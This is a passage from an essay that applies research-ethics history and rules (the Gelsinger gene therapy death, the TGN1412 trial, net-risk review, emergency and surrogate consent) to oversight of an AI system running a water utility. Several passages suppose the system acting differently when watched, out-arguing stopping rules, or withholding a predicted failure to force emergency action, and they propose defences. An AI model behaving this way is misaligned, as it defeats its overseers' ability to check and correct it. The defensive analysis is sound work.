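Kumar has no complete solution. He suggests that the only real one may be to remove the difference in power, and doubts that this is entirely possible. A utility can't make its manager as clever as the system, but it can limit the information the system has about her. For example, it could withhold the record of her past decisions from the system that writes the summaries. The system would be worse at picking out the risks she cares about, but it would also have less information about how to get her approval.

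## Consent to risks nobody can state: first-in-human trials

Even if the water system fairly discloses all the information it has, the manager could approve a plan with an undiscovered danger. Nobody has seen what the new compound does to old pipes over a winter or to people who drink it for years. Medical researchers face the same problem when they first give a new drug to people. They know its risks only from laboratory and animal studies, and the main purpose of a first-in-human trial is usually to find out what dose is safe.

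Researchers disclose some risks to a volunteer in a first-in-human trial. They may also withhold risks they know about, and there may be others that are still unknown. On Millum and Bromwich's account, a withheld risk makes her consent invalid, but an unknown one does not. She can't tell the two apart, since neither appears on the consent form.

A volunteer in a first-in-human trial can accept that something unforeseen may hurt or kill her, even though she can't agree to a particular injury that nobody can describe. Members of an expedition accept the dangers of unmapped country in much the same way. The volunteer's agreement means little unless she knows how limited the evidence is. She needs to hear that few or no people have had the drug, what happened to the animals and any people who did, and what would make the researchers stop. The researchers know all of this, so her consent depends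 on their candor.

### Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was born with too little ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), an enzyme the liver uses to dispose of ammonia. According to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*, the deficiency affects one person in 40,000 to 80,000, and babies with none of the enzyme usually die. Gelsinger had a mild form because some of his cells carried a working gene. He controlled it with a low-protein diet and, by age sixteen, nearly fifty pills a day. In December 1998 he fell into a coma and almost died, but a newer drug returned his ammonia to normal, and a week later he was back at school.

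His specialist had told him that fall about a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and he enrolled after he turned eighteen. The researchers put a working OTC gene into a disabled adenovirus, a type of virus that often causes colds, and infused it into the artery that feeds the liver. They planned six groups of volunteers, each receiving about three times the dose of the group before. They were looking for a safe dose and did not expect any volunteer to benefit.

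High doses of an early version of the virus had killed monkeys. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute and sponsored the trial, explains in *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* (2009) why his team still thought the trial safe. They used a third version, which was less toxic in mice, and set the top human dose at one-seventeenth of the first-version dose that had made monkeys severely ill. They believed this gave a safety margin of 100 to 1,000. Baboons given the top human dose had only minor, passing abnormalities.

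The researchers first considered testing the treatment on dying newborns. They chose adults with mild disease instead, partly because they doubted that the parents of a dying baby could consent freely. These adults could consent, but they had less to gain and more to lose. Some members of a federal advisory committee questioned this choice, but the committee approved the plan by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. Wilson himself has since questioned the choice of adults.

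In *Jesse's Intent*, Paul Gelsinger describes the June 1999 consent meeting for his son Jesse. A doctor spent 45 minutes with the family. He mentioned flu-like symptoms, a danger of blood clots and a remote chance of hepatitis, and said that Jesse would not benefit. The form warned that liver inflammation could be life-threatening. The only risk given as a number was a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from the liver biopsy a week after the infusion. Paul thought the biopsy was the most dangerous part and booked his flight to Philadelphia to be there for it.

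In a later phone call, another researcher told him that the latest patient's ability to excrete ammonia had risen by 50 percent after treatment. "Wow! This really works," he replied. They did not discuss the dangers. Jesse understood that he might die, and told his father that the worst that could happen was that he would die and help doctors save sick babies.

Jesse Gelsinger received the trial's highest dose on September 13, 1999. By the next morning he was jaundiced and confused. His blood began to clot abnormally, then his lungs and other organs failed, and he died on September 17.

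### What the regulators found

In a 2002 notice to Wilson, the FDA, the US drug regulator, accused him of repeatedly and deliberately violating federal rules. The FDA removed participants' names from the notice, but some of the findings clearly concern Gelsinger. The protocol required an ammonia level below 70 micromoles, and one participant had measured 114 and 91 in the days before his infusion. Wilson confirms that regulators considered Gelsinger ineligible because of these readings. He says that ammonia fluctuates a lot in this disease and that the clinicians thought the readings unimportant, but he concedes that the protocol did not allow for that judgment. The team had also agreed that a man could only be treated third in any dose group, because men with the deficiency may be more fragile, but Gelsinger was treated second.

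The protocol required the team to halt the trial if one volunteer had a severe toxic reaction. Two volunteers had severe rises in liver enzymes, a sign of liver damage, but the team continued. Five weeks before Gelsinger's infusion, Wilson reported to the university's ethics board that there had been no significant toxicity and that everyone had remained well. A halt might only have delayed the trial, because the FDA knew of at least one severe reaction and had responded by requiring an extra volunteer at that dose.

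The team also did not update the consent form as new evidence of harm emerged. In October 1998 a monkey given the trial's own version of the virus developed a clotting disorder, and two monkeys given related versions became so ill with it that researchers had to kill them. The team treated two more people over the next five months without telling them about the monkeys. The form also never mentioned the chills, nausea and vomiting that most volunteers had.

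Institute officials said in their defense that the two dead monkeys belonged to unrelated studies and that the third had received a far larger dose than any volunteer, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *FDA rips into Penn gene study* (2000). Wilson writes that the team discussed the monkeys, decided the findings added nothing new, and planned to include them in the next annual report. He now considers this a mistake and advises, "If you think about reporting it, then do so!" He also thinks deciding everything in team meetings weakened each person's sense of responsibility.

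Wilson and his family owned 30 percent of Genovo, a company that gave his institute over $4 million a year, and the university owned 3.2 percent. The consent form disclosed in one sentence that Wilson, Genovo and the university had a financial interest in a successful outcome, but not how large it was. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, Wilson was due stock valued at about $13.5 million, though its price later fell sharply. He denied that money had influenced any clinical decision, but later concluded that nobody could convincingly rule it out and that disclosure was not enough.

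The FDA closed all the institute's trials in January 2000. The family sued and settled within weeks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005) describes a settlement in which the university and a children's hospital in Washington each agreed to pay just over $500,000 and Wilson was barred from sponsoring trials for five years. None of the three admitted wrongdoing. After regulators reminded researchers elsewhere to report side effects in gene therapy trials, they received nearly 700 reports, some about deaths before Gelsinger's. A risk unknown to one team could have been familiar to another, so in 2004 the government opened a public database of these trials.

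### What nobody could have told him

Wilson maintains, with good support, that the available data did not predict the reaction that killed Gelsinger. A nineteen-year-old woman had received the same dose shortly before him and had only fever, flu-like symptoms and temporary laboratory abnormalities. The researchers spent years looking for the difference between the two patients. A 2020 paper listed on the University of Pennsylvania's page *James M. Wilson, MD, PhD* attributes Gelsinger's reaction partly to antibodies that had bound to the virus.

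But the clotting disorder seen in the monkeys also contributed to his death. Nobody could have told him how likely it was, but the team could have told him that it had happened to animals at higher doses, that earlier volunteers had severe liver reactions, and that nobody had shown the treatment to work in people. He wanted to help others and might well have gone ahead anyway, but he would have done so with a fair idea of how little anyone knew. Instead, the one number he was given drew his father's attention to the biopsy.

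### A dose that looked five hundred times too small to hurt

The next disaster involved no comparable concealment. TGN1412 was an antibody designed to activate immune cells called T cells by binding to CD28, a molecule on their surface. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped it would treat autoimmune disease. On March 13, 2006, six healthy men at Northwick Park Hospital in London received it at about the same time. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* recounts that all six were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours because their T cells had released a flood of inflammatory signals. All survived, some with permanent injuries. The BMJ's *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design* reports that the UK medicines regulator found the researchers had followed the protocol and given the correct dose.

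The dose in the protocol was the problem. In *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, Sims works through two ways of choosing it. The usual method took the largest dose that did monkeys no visible harm and divided it by a safety factor. The other is based on the smallest amount that would affect human cells.

| Step | Dose per kilogram of body weight |
|---|---|
| Largest dose with no visible harm in monkeys | 50 mg |
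| Equivalent for a person, after adjusting for body size | 16 mg |
| After the usual tenfold safety factor | 1.6 mg |
| Dose the volunteers received | 0.1 mg |
| Dose expected to make human T cells start multiplying | about 0.003 mg |
| Dose expected to fill under 10 percent of CD28 molecules | about 0.001 mg |

TeGenero's starting dose was cautious by the usual method. The company took the human equivalent of the dose monkeys had tolerated and divided it by 160 instead of the usual 10, which put the starting dose 500 times below what the monkeys had received. But a man weighing 70 kg still received 7 mg, which gave a concentration of 18.7 nanomolar in his 2.5 liters of blood plasma. The antibody fills half of its targets at 1.88 nanomolar, and at a free concentration C it fills a share of C / (C + 1.88). About 17.8 nanomolar remained free after some had bound, so the share was 17.8 / 19.7,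 or roughly 90 percent. That might be acceptable for a drug that blocks its target, but TGN1412 activated its target, so the first dose was already close to its full effect.

The safety factor failed because it assumes that people react as monkeys do, only more strongly. The type of T cell that caused the reaction in people does not carry CD28 in the monkeys, a fact that *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* describes as unknown in 2006. If an animal can't have the reaction, a dose that is harmless to it gives no information about the risk of that reaction in people, whatever number one divides the dose by.

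Scientists took six years to explain the reaction fully, but some of the danger could have been discovered beforehand. A review of the case, *TGN1412*, faults the developers for running too few tests on human cells and taking too little notice of a mild release of the same inflammatory signals in the monkeys. So a risk may count as unknown only because nobody ran a fairly cheap test.

In 2007, European regulators adopted guidance that asks researchers to work out both doses for high-risk drugs and start from the lower one. Sims summarizes this as "start with the lowest dose you think is active." For TGN1412 that would have been about 0.001 mg, a hundredth of what the men received. The rule's weakness is that it depends on knowing what the drug does. The calculation for T-cell multiplication relied on the mouse antibody that TGN1412 was based on, and nobody knew how the two antibodies compared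 in strength.

### Going slowly, and stopping

A low first dose only postpones the danger, because the researchers have to raise the dose until the drug has an effect. With some drugs the effect rises sharply over a narrow dose range instead of growing gradually, and Gelsinger's doctors concluded that theirs was one of these. Smaller dose increases help, and Sims also suggests splitting a dose, for example giving 10 percent on the first day, 30 percent on the second and the rest on the third.

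It also helps to treat one person first. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reports that, after the London trial, an expert group led by Gordon Duff recommended doing this and waiting long enough for any reaction to appear before treating the next person. If the London team had done so, one man would probably have been injured instead of six. However, the wait protects only the later participants, and only if someone acts on what happened to the first.

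In January 2016, researchers in Rennes, France, were testing BIA 10-2474, a drug meant to treat pain and other conditions. Many volunteers had taken single doses without serious trouble, and a group of six was now taking 50 mg every day. On the fifth day, one of the six fell ill and went to the hospital. The next morning, the researchers gave the others another dose. The first man died, and four of the other five had neurological symptoms. French government inspectors faulted the company running the trial for not suspending it, for reporting the emergency late, and for not telling the other volunteers enough to decide whether to continue. European regulators revised their guidance in 2017 to cover repeated doses and to require clearer stopping rules.

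The inspectors' point about the other volunteers matters for consent because the risk of brain injury was unknown when the men enrolled, but by that morning the researchers had a strong hint of it. By continuing without telling the men, the researchers withheld that information. Volunteers who agree to face unforeseen dangers should also be able to count on hearing about them as they emerge.

Several people died in gene therapy trials in 2025. The first child to receive Capsida Biotherapeutics' treatment for a severe genetic epilepsy died in September, and the company paused its trial. In May, a participant in Rocket Pharmaceuticals' trial for a rare heart disease died of complications after the company added a drug meant to make the treatment safer. The FDA stopped the trial, then let it resume in August with a lower dose and at least four weeks between participants. It also halted Sarepta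 Therapeutics' trials for a group of muscle diseases after a man in one of them died of liver failure. Capsida's case shows that treating participants one at a time cannot protect the first participant.

The Pennsylvania trial had nearly all of these precautions on paper. The team waited between volunteers, sent its data to the FDA before each dose increase, and took almost two and a half years to treat eighteen people. But the people who decided whether a reaction was bad enough to stop the trial also wanted it to continue. According to *Jesse's Intent*, the nurse who had witnessed Gelsinger's consent resigned about ten days before he took part because nobody would properly answer her questions about side effects. Independent monitors are there to ask such questions, and they have the power to halt a trial. Ethics boards limit the risk beforehand, however much risk volunteers are willing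 to accept, but the boards in this case were relying on Wilson's reports.

Even a well-run small trial can miss serious harms. If a drug killed 15 percent of the people who took it, a trial of eighteen people would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no deaths. *Vision on gyrate atrophy* mentions a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease after which two children died of liver failure out of more than 2,000 treated. A trial of eighteen would miss a risk of that size about 98 times in 100. Other harms can appear too late for a trial to detect. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* describes other gene therapy trials in which the treatment caused leukemia in five patients. Wilson, Shchelochkov and Gallagher (2012) report in *Hepatocellular carcinoma in a research subject with ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency* that a woman from Gelsinger's trial had liver cancer fourteen years later, though the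 deficiency may have caused it.

### Trying the new water in stages

The laboratory results for the new compound play the same role for the manager as the monkey tests did for TeGenero. Before relying on them, she should ask whether the tests could have shown the harm she is worried about. If the laboratory used clean new pipes, even perfect results are no evidence about scale in old iron ones. Her staff could dig up a length of the eastern mains and run the treated water through it for a few months. This is a cheap test, similar to what TeGenero should have done with human cells.

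If that goes well, the utility could treat one small district, starting with the smallest dose of the compound that should have a measurable effect. It should keep the old pumping schedule there, because if it changed both and residents fell ill, nobody would know which change was responsible. The length of each stage should depend on the slowest harm the manager hopes to catch. A month would probably reveal bad taste, discolored water or bacteria, but detecting corrosion that depends on the season would take a year.

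She should write the stopping rules before the first stage, with limits on things her staff can measure themselves, such as lead at the tap. The operator on duty should be able to switch back to the old treatment without asking her or the system. Wilson's team had a clear rule but found reasons not to stop after each reaction. An AI system far better at argument than the people around it could find more persuasive reasons, so only the board should be able to restart a stage, after hearing from someone outside the utility.

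Because the manager approves each stage separately, she accepts a small exposure to unknown risks each time instead of all of it at once. If the system finds evidence of a new danger between stages, it must tell her before she decides on the next one. The system considers hundreds of possibilities, so it could hardly follow Wilson's rule for all of them, but it could follow the rule for any new evidence that raises its estimate of a serious harm.

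Staging works when harm appears early and at small scale, but some harms don't appear that way. Suppose the compound gives 1 person in 10,000 a serious illness. In a pilot district of 500 people, there is only about a 5 percent chance that anyone falls ill during the pilot, and a doctor might not connect one case to the water. If the whole town drinks it, about three people will fall ill. Cancers that take fifteen years to develop would not show up in any pilot the board would wait for. Other failures happen only at full scale. During the pilot, the utility can flush the district with water from the rest of the town, but once everyone has the new water, there is no other water to flush with.

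Some actions have no equivalent of a low starting dose. If the system proposed releasing a microbe into the river to break down a pollutant, even a small first release might multiply and spread downstream, and the manager could not take it back.

Pilots have a further weakness as tests of an AI system's plans, because the system, unlike a drug, can act differently when someone is watching. It runs the dosing equipment and knows which district is under observation, so it could take particular care there if it wanted the plan approved. Her staff should therefore run the pilot on settings they can later reproduce without the system.

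The capability gap also makes it harder to say that a risk is unknown. TeGenero knew more than its volunteers about TGN1412, but it didn't know that the monkeys' cells lacked the molecule. The water system may foresee a danger that no chemist would, and the manager would think nobody could have foreseen it. Before each stage, she should ask it to list the worst outcomes it cannot rule out and how confident it is in its forecast. She should ask the developer a similar question, since it may know of another utility that considered the compound and turned it down. The answers may be incomplete, but if she keeps them, investigators can later check whether a harm was unknown or withheld.

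## Why research ethics limits risk even when the participant consents

Trying the new water in stages would reveal some dangers early, but it does not determine how much danger the manager may accept. In medical research, volunteers do not decide this alone. A committee reviews each trial before researchers recruit anyone, and it can forbid a trial that well-informed adults would gladly join.

### Consent as one requirement among several

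*The Nuremberg Code* begins by calling the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential." But its fifth point separately forbids any experiment that researchers have "an a priori reason to believe" will kill or disable someone. It suggests one possible exception, for experiments in which the physicians are also subjects. The sixth point adds that the risk must never exceed what the humanitarian importance of the problem justifies.

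The US Department of Health and Human Services publishes the two main American texts. One of them, *Read the Belmont Report*, contains the principles that a national commission set out in 1979. The commission based consent on respect for persons. It based the weighing of risks on beneficence, the obligation to protect people from harm and do them good. It wrote that inhumane treatment is "never morally justified", and that committees should be "extraordinarily insistent" on a justification when a trial could seriously impair someone. The justification would usually be a likely benefit to the participant, but in rare cases it could be that the participant was very clearly acting of their own free will.

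HHS's *UNOFFICIAL Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) contains the regulation that governs most federally funded research. Section 46.111 lets a committee approve a trial only if the researchers have minimized the risks and the remaining risks are "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits" and to the knowledge the trial should produce. Consent is a separate requirement, so the committee must reject a trial with unreasonable risks even if every participant would give informed consent. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, revised in 2024, also requires the importance of the research to outweigh the risks, and it holds researchers responsible for protecting participants even after they consent.

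These documents set no numerical limit on risk for adults who can consent. Segal and Wendler (2024) report in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* that most regulations set no limit for these adults, though most committees think some risks are too high for anyone. The rules are stricter for people who cannot consent, such as small children. A trial that offers them no benefit may expose them only to minimal risk, which usually means the risks of daily life, or to slightly more than minimal risk. So consent raises the level of risk that researchers may impose, and the dispute is over how much.

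### What the committee decides

An American ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must have at least five members, including at least one non-scientist and at least one person with no connection to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest may not take part in a review, except to answer questions. The board can approve a trial, demand changes or reject it. It can also send someone to watch researchers obtain consent, and it reviews most of the riskier trials again at least once a year.

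*Risks and Benefits of Research*, UC Davis' guidance for its researchers, describes the review board as judging whether the expected benefit "justifies inviting any person to undertake the risks." The board decides whether the researchers may ask volunteers to take part, and does not have to predict whether they would accept.

Under the American rule, boards also may not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained in a trial. A board could therefore approve a study that was safe for its volunteers even if the results might help someone make a weapon. A committee that reviewed AI actions would need a broader mandate, because many of the people such actions could harm take no part in them.

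### The net-risks test on an invented trial

In *Assessing research risks systematically*, Wendler and Miller proposed a three-step method for committees. They define the net risk of a procedure as the amount by which its risks exceed its potential medical benefit to the participant, compared with the alternatives available to her.

Suppose a company wants to test a new drug on 100 patients with a kidney disease. Half will take the new drug, and half will take an older drug that interests the researchers because it works differently. All the patients will give blood each month for a year. They will also have two kidney biopsies purely for research. In each biopsy, a doctor removes a sample of the kidney with a needle.

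The committee should first remove any risk the study can do without. If the company had planned a third biopsy and a blood test could provide the same information, the third biopsy would have to go. The committee then compares each procedure with the patient's best alternative, which may be to have nothing done:

| Procedure | Best alternative | Net risk |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | The current drug, which experts think is about as good | None |
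| Older drug | The current drug, which causes nausea in 10 percent of patients instead of 15 percent | Five extra cases of nausea per 100 patients |
| Two biopsies | No biopsies | All of their risk, including a small chance of death |
| Twelve blood draws | No blood draws | Brief pain and bruising |

The older drug does patients more good than harm, but it still has a net risk because they would be slightly better off with the current one.

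In the second step, the committee decides whether each net risk is excessive and whether the knowledge is worth the risk. The biopsies are the difficult case. Segal and Wendler cite estimates of the risk of death from a kidney biopsy ranging from about 1 in 8,000 to 3 in 1,000, a 24-fold difference. Suppose the committee settles on 1 in 2,000.

The third step is to add up the net risks for each patient. With two biopsies, a patient's risk of death is about 1 in 1,000, and she also faces the blood draws and perhaps the nausea. The committee may not subtract the benefit she expects from the new drug, because a promising enough drug could then justify any number of biopsies. Wendler and Miller call this mistake the "package deal."

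Across all 100 patients, there is about a 10 percent chance that a biopsy kills someone. That chance is 2.5 percent under the lowest estimate and about 45 percent under the highest, so the method is only as reliable as the committee's estimates.

The test also does not determine whether a risk of 1 in 1,000 is too high. Some, including the philosopher Alex John London, would compare it with the risks society already lets adults take for the benefit of others, as when they fight fires or donate organs. Segal and Wendler put the risk of dying from donating a kidney at 0.03 to 0.06 percent. One biopsy, at 0.05 percent, is within that range, but two, at 0.1 percent, are above it. A committee that followed London might therefore allow one and ask the company to justify the second.

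Segal and Wendler object that this comparison does not explain why the donor's risk is acceptable. The comparison is also inexact, because a donated kidney goes to someone who needs it, while a biopsy may teach researchers nothing.

*The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* describes a rival method, Charles Weijer and Paul Miller's component analysis. A committee first separates the procedures that might treat the patient from those that serve only the research. Treatments must then satisfy clinical equipoise, meaning that experts honestly disagree about which treatment is best. The older drug would fail because everyone agrees it is slightly worse, but the committee could still approve the biopsies.

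Wendler and Miller think such results are arbitrary. They compare two studies in which depressed patients go without medication for the same length of time. Under a method like Weijer and Miller's, a committee could approve this in a brain-scan study but not in a treatment trial with an untreated group, even if the risks and the value of the research were the same. *Refuting the net risks test* (2007), a reply in the same journal issue, treats the approach Wendler and Miller criticize as the dominant one in research ethics.

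### A perfectly informed volunteer

Segal and Wendler imagine a trial in which each of ten adults has a 50 percent chance of dying. The trial has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a slightly better treatment for a common illness. On average, five participants would die, so if the treatment would save more than 50,000 lives, the trial would be expected to save more people than it killed. Segal and Wendler think it would still be unethical, mainly because of what it does to the participants. Suppose the ten understand all this as well as the researchers do, face no pressure, and still want to join.

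One common reason for limiting risk is that trial participants often understand little of what they agree to. This does not apply to these ten, though a committee that can't tell them apart from people who have misjudged the danger may still need a rule for everyone. Segal and Wendler give a deeper version of this reason. They argue that we are better off if consent, the power to make other people's acts permissible, has limits. Almost nobody would benefit from being able to consent to slavery or Russian roulette, and people who could might do so by mistake. But Segal and Wendler accept that if we never made mistakes, the broadest possible power might be best for us, so this reason for a limit weakens as volunteers understand more.

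Another reason is that researchers are responsible for what they do, even when the participant consents. If a friend asks you to spin the cylinder of a revolver and pull the trigger at his head, you have a reason to refuse however well he understands the odds. Segal and Wendler similarly think that respecting a person includes taking her basic interests seriously as well as her choices. They accept that it may be disrespectful to stop a climber who finds great meaning in a dangerous sport. Research volunteers are usually in a different position because they have safer ways to help others.

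This explains why a researcher should refuse to run the trial, but it is less clear why a committee should stop another researcher who is willing to run it. The Nuremberg Code's exception for physicians who also serve as subjects may help. A physician who takes the same risk as her subjects shows that she does not value their lives less than her own, while a researcher who stays safe gives no such evidence.

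Some writers base the limit on public trust, because a trial that killed five volunteers would probably discourage people from joining others. This reason also applies when the volunteers' consent is perfect. But Segal and Wendler point out that it would allow the trial if the researchers kept it secret or ran it while a war distracted the public, so it can't be the main objection.

Finally, a trial may affect people besides the volunteer, such as her children or anyone she might infect. Her consent covers only the risks to herself, so this reason for limiting risk applies however well informed she is.

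### The right to take a risk

Shaw (2014) argues in *The right to participate in high-risk research* that committees should never reject a study because it is too dangerous, and should only make sure that volunteers hear a full explanation of the risks and benefits. Segal and Wendler connect this view with the libertarian claim that competent adults may decide what happens to their own bodies. They also list the bioethicist Nir Eyal among those who deny any absolute limit on risk.

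The history of kidney donation partly supports Shaw. *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models* recounts that until the 1960s, people could not give a kidney to a stranger, ostensibly for their own protection and partly because others feared that such donors were deranged. Many people have since done so, saving thousands of lives. Wendler and Miller observe that a ban on all dangerous research is hard to reconcile with letting adults become soldiers and firefighters, though they expect that permitting such research would lead to serious abuses.

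*On the Alleged Right to Participate in High‐Risk Research* calls the right Shaw defends ill-founded. His proposal also depends entirely on explanations to volunteers, and the studies of trial participants give little reason to rely on those. A volunteer who could name the risk of death might still believe the researchers had chosen the treatment for her own good.

Human challenge trials test these arguments in practice. Researchers deliberately infect volunteers, for example to find out whether a vaccine works. According to *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* (2020), recent trials had no reported participant deaths and serious lasting harm was extremely rare, though some bad outcomes may have gone unpublished. Many of these trials make people severely ill for a short time, so committees allow healthy adults to suffer for the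 benefit of others.

COVID-19 raised the possibility of accepting more danger than usual. *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* lists several proposed limits on risk. One would rule out infections that are irreversible, incurable or possibly fatal, which on a strict reading would have excluded COVID-19. Another would set the limit at a 1 percent risk of death, which is at least sixteen times the risk of donating a kidney. If 50 volunteers each faced a 1 percent risk, there would be a 40 percent chance of at least one death.

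These proposals differ so much that they can hardly be approximations of one agreed limit. *Taking the principle of the primacy of the human being seriously* treats as unsettled which duties justify a limit, how to set it, and who should set it. Even so, a committee can reject Segal and Wendler's 50 percent trial without knowing exactly where the limit lies.

### A review that comes before the approver

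The water system's summary could truthfully state that no public water supply has used the new compound. If people then fell ill, the developer might say that the manager knew this and signed.

Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, object to this use of consent in hospitals that adopt AI tools. They argue that a hospital must establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair before it separates the uses that patients can choose from those that are part of how the hospital runs. A patient can decline to discuss her symptoms with a mental health chatbot before making a therapy appointment, but she typically can't opt out of software that warns staff when someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

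A reasonable patient would certainly want to know if her doctor had good reason to think a tool was faulty. But Spector-Bagdady and London argue that telling her and getting her agreement does not make it right to use the tool. Informed consent, they write, "cannot legitimize lax evidentiary standards."

On this reasoning, a dangerous proposal should have to pass a review before it reaches the manager. The reviewers would decide whether the evidence is good enough and the risk low enough for anyone to approve the plan. The manager would then decide whether the town wants it. Her approval could not excuse a risk that the reviewers should have rejected, and the reviewers and the developer would remain responsible for their own decisions.

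Reviewers could use the net-risks test to assess the chemistry, the pumping schedule and the alarm reset separately, so the money saved by pumping at night could not justify the risk of an untried compound. Leaving the alarms alone would mean putting up with false alarms, but a missed burst is worse, so the reviewers would probably remove the reset from the proposal. They would not need to understand the chemistry to do so.

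They would also need to decide how much net risk to tolerate. *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks* explains that any net risk makes a treatment inappropriate in ordinary medical care, while research can justify a small net risk. The residents have not volunteered for an experiment, so the standard for ordinary care seems closer to their situation.

No committee could meet about every command a programming agent tries to run. American ethics boards have a quicker procedure for listed kinds of minimal-risk research, in which a single experienced member may approve a study but only the full board may reject it. A quick reviewer of AI actions, whether a person or a program, should be able to block actions as well as approve them, since a mistaken refusal usually causes only a short delay. The American rule that researchers may not change an approved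 trial without fresh approval, except to remove an immediate hazard, would also transfer to AI agents almost unchanged.

Some proposals for governing AI would similarly put the burden of proof on the developer. One is the safety case, which engineers already use in fields such as nuclear power. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers can challenge the argument one step at a time, which is easier than working out the risk from scratch. For example, the water system's developer might argue that the compound cannot reach a harmful concentration because a mechanical valve limits the flow, and an engineer could check the valve.

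The weakness of a safety case is that its author chooses the argument. If the system wrote its own, the reviewers would face an author that can out-argue expert debaters, so they should give little credit to any step they can't test, however convincing it sounds.

Under other proposals, outside evaluators would examine AI systems before or during use. They could test the water system on plans with known flaws and compare its summaries with its full analysis. But formal independence may not be enough. An American board needs only one member from outside the institution, and the boards that oversaw Jesse Gelsinger's trial relied on the sponsor's reports. Evaluators would need direct access to the system and its records, and the developer should not be able to choose or dismiss them.

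### When the reviewers can't judge the risk either

The risks of even ordinary trials are hard to judge. In *Evaluating the Risks of Clinical Research*, Rid, Emanuel and Wendler report that committees have no systematic framework for assessing risk and rely on intuition, which can lead them to ignore relevant data. Segal and Wendler add that people tend to overrate the danger of unfamiliar activities. Reviewers might therefore reject a safe compound because it is new, and later approve a dangerous one because the AI system has proposed several like it.

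An American review board that lacks expertise may invite specialists, who can advise but not vote. This works because someone usually understands the question. If the AI water system's plan relies on chemistry that no chemist understands, the town has no such person to invite. Another AI system could take the specialist's place, also without a vote, and would be most useful if it identified flaws that people could confirm. If it only reported that the plan was safe, the reviewers would learn little.

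Forbidding any plan with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious illness does not solve this problem if only the system can estimate the chance, because the limit then depends on the system being right. The reviewers would do better to limit what people can measure, such as how many residents drink the new water, for how long, and how quickly the staff can restore the old supply. A rule that no untried compound may reach more than 500 people in its first year limits the damage even if the forecast is badly wrong, provided the harm cannot spread beyond them.

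If nobody can check the evidence for a plan or contain its effects, the reviewers should reject it. They will sometimes reject a plan that would have done the town a lot of good, and this will happen more often as the capability gap grows. Shaw would make a similar complaint about ethics committees, and he would be partly right. But his argument doesn't justify the manager overruling the reviewers, because it concerns people who volunteer to risk their own bodies, and she would be risking other people's.

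## Acting without consent: emergencies, surrogates and third parties

Nobody has asked the residents who would drink the new water to approve it. Doctors also treat people who have not consented, but usually because those patients are unconscious or too ill to decide. The rules for treating such patients are relevant to AI actions that can't wait for an approver, but they help much less with the residents, who are able to answer.

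### When there is no time to ask

In *Canterbury*, Robinson described emergencies as an exception to the duty to disclose. A doctor may treat without consent if the patient is unconscious or otherwise unable to give it, and the harm of not treating is imminent and outweighs any harm the treatment threatens. The doctor should still try to get a relative's consent if there is time.

Under these conditions, a surgeon who finds a slow-growing tumor while a patient is under anesthetic can't rely on the exception, because the patient will wake long before the tumor harms her. A surgeon also can't use it to try an operation more dangerous than the injury. It doesn't cover a patient who would need an hour to follow the explanation, because she can still consent. As with therapeutic privilege, the doctor has to produce the evidence that the exception applies.

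The emergency exception does not override a refusal. In 1979, an Ontario doctor gave blood to Georgette Malette, who was unconscious after a car accident, although a nurse had found a card in her purse refusing transfusions on religious grounds. He may well have saved her life. She sued for battery and won $20,000, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in 1990.

Closing a valve on a bursting main when nobody answers the phone would meet Robinson's conditions. Switching to the new chemistry never could, because waiting a year would cost the town some money and leave the by-products at their current level.

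Unlike a doctor, an AI system may be able to cause the shortage of time that prevents it from asking for approval. If it predicts on Monday that a main will fail on Thursday but doesn't report this until Thursday, there is no time to ask only because it waited. The utility should therefore measure the time available from the system's first prediction of the failure, which its logs should record. Emergencies that happen every month are also a poor reason to skip approval, because the board can decide beforehand how the system may respond.

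### Deciding as the patient would have decided

If a patient will not recover in time to make a decision, a surrogate has to make it for her. American courts usually ask the surrogate for a substituted judgment, meaning the decision the patient would have made herself. If nobody knows what she would have wanted, the surrogate chooses what would benefit her most, which is the best-interests standard. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* uses best interests throughout, but it requires the decision-maker to consider the patient's past and present wishes, beliefs and values, so the two standards often lead to the same answer.

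Courts have disagreed about how much evidence of a patient's wishes is enough. Nancy Cruzan had been in a vegetative state since a car crash in 1983, and her parents wanted doctors to stop feeding her through a tube. Missouri required clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this, and its highest court judged her remarks to a housemate too unreliable. In 1990, the US Supreme Court held that Missouri could insist on its standard, partly because a mistaken decision to stop feeding her, unlike a mistaken decision to continue, could not be corrected later.

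Relatives are not very good at predicting what patients want. In a 2006 review, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients chose treatments for imagined illnesses, and the surrogates predicted their choices correctly 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random yes-or-no guesses. Surrogates did no better if the patient had picked them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

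In a 1992 study, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients how strictly others should follow their instructions if they developed dementia. Thirty-nine percent would have allowed no leeway, and 31 percent would have let their doctor and surrogate overrule the instructions completely. A relative's authority may therefore rest partly on the patient's trust in that person, and not only on how accurately the relative predicts the patient's wishes.

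### Prediction by algorithm

Wendler and others have proposed a "patient preference predictor." Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want in various conditions, then use a patient's age, sex, religion and other characteristics to estimate which treatment she would choose. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalized version, a language model trained on what the patient has written and on records of her past decisions.

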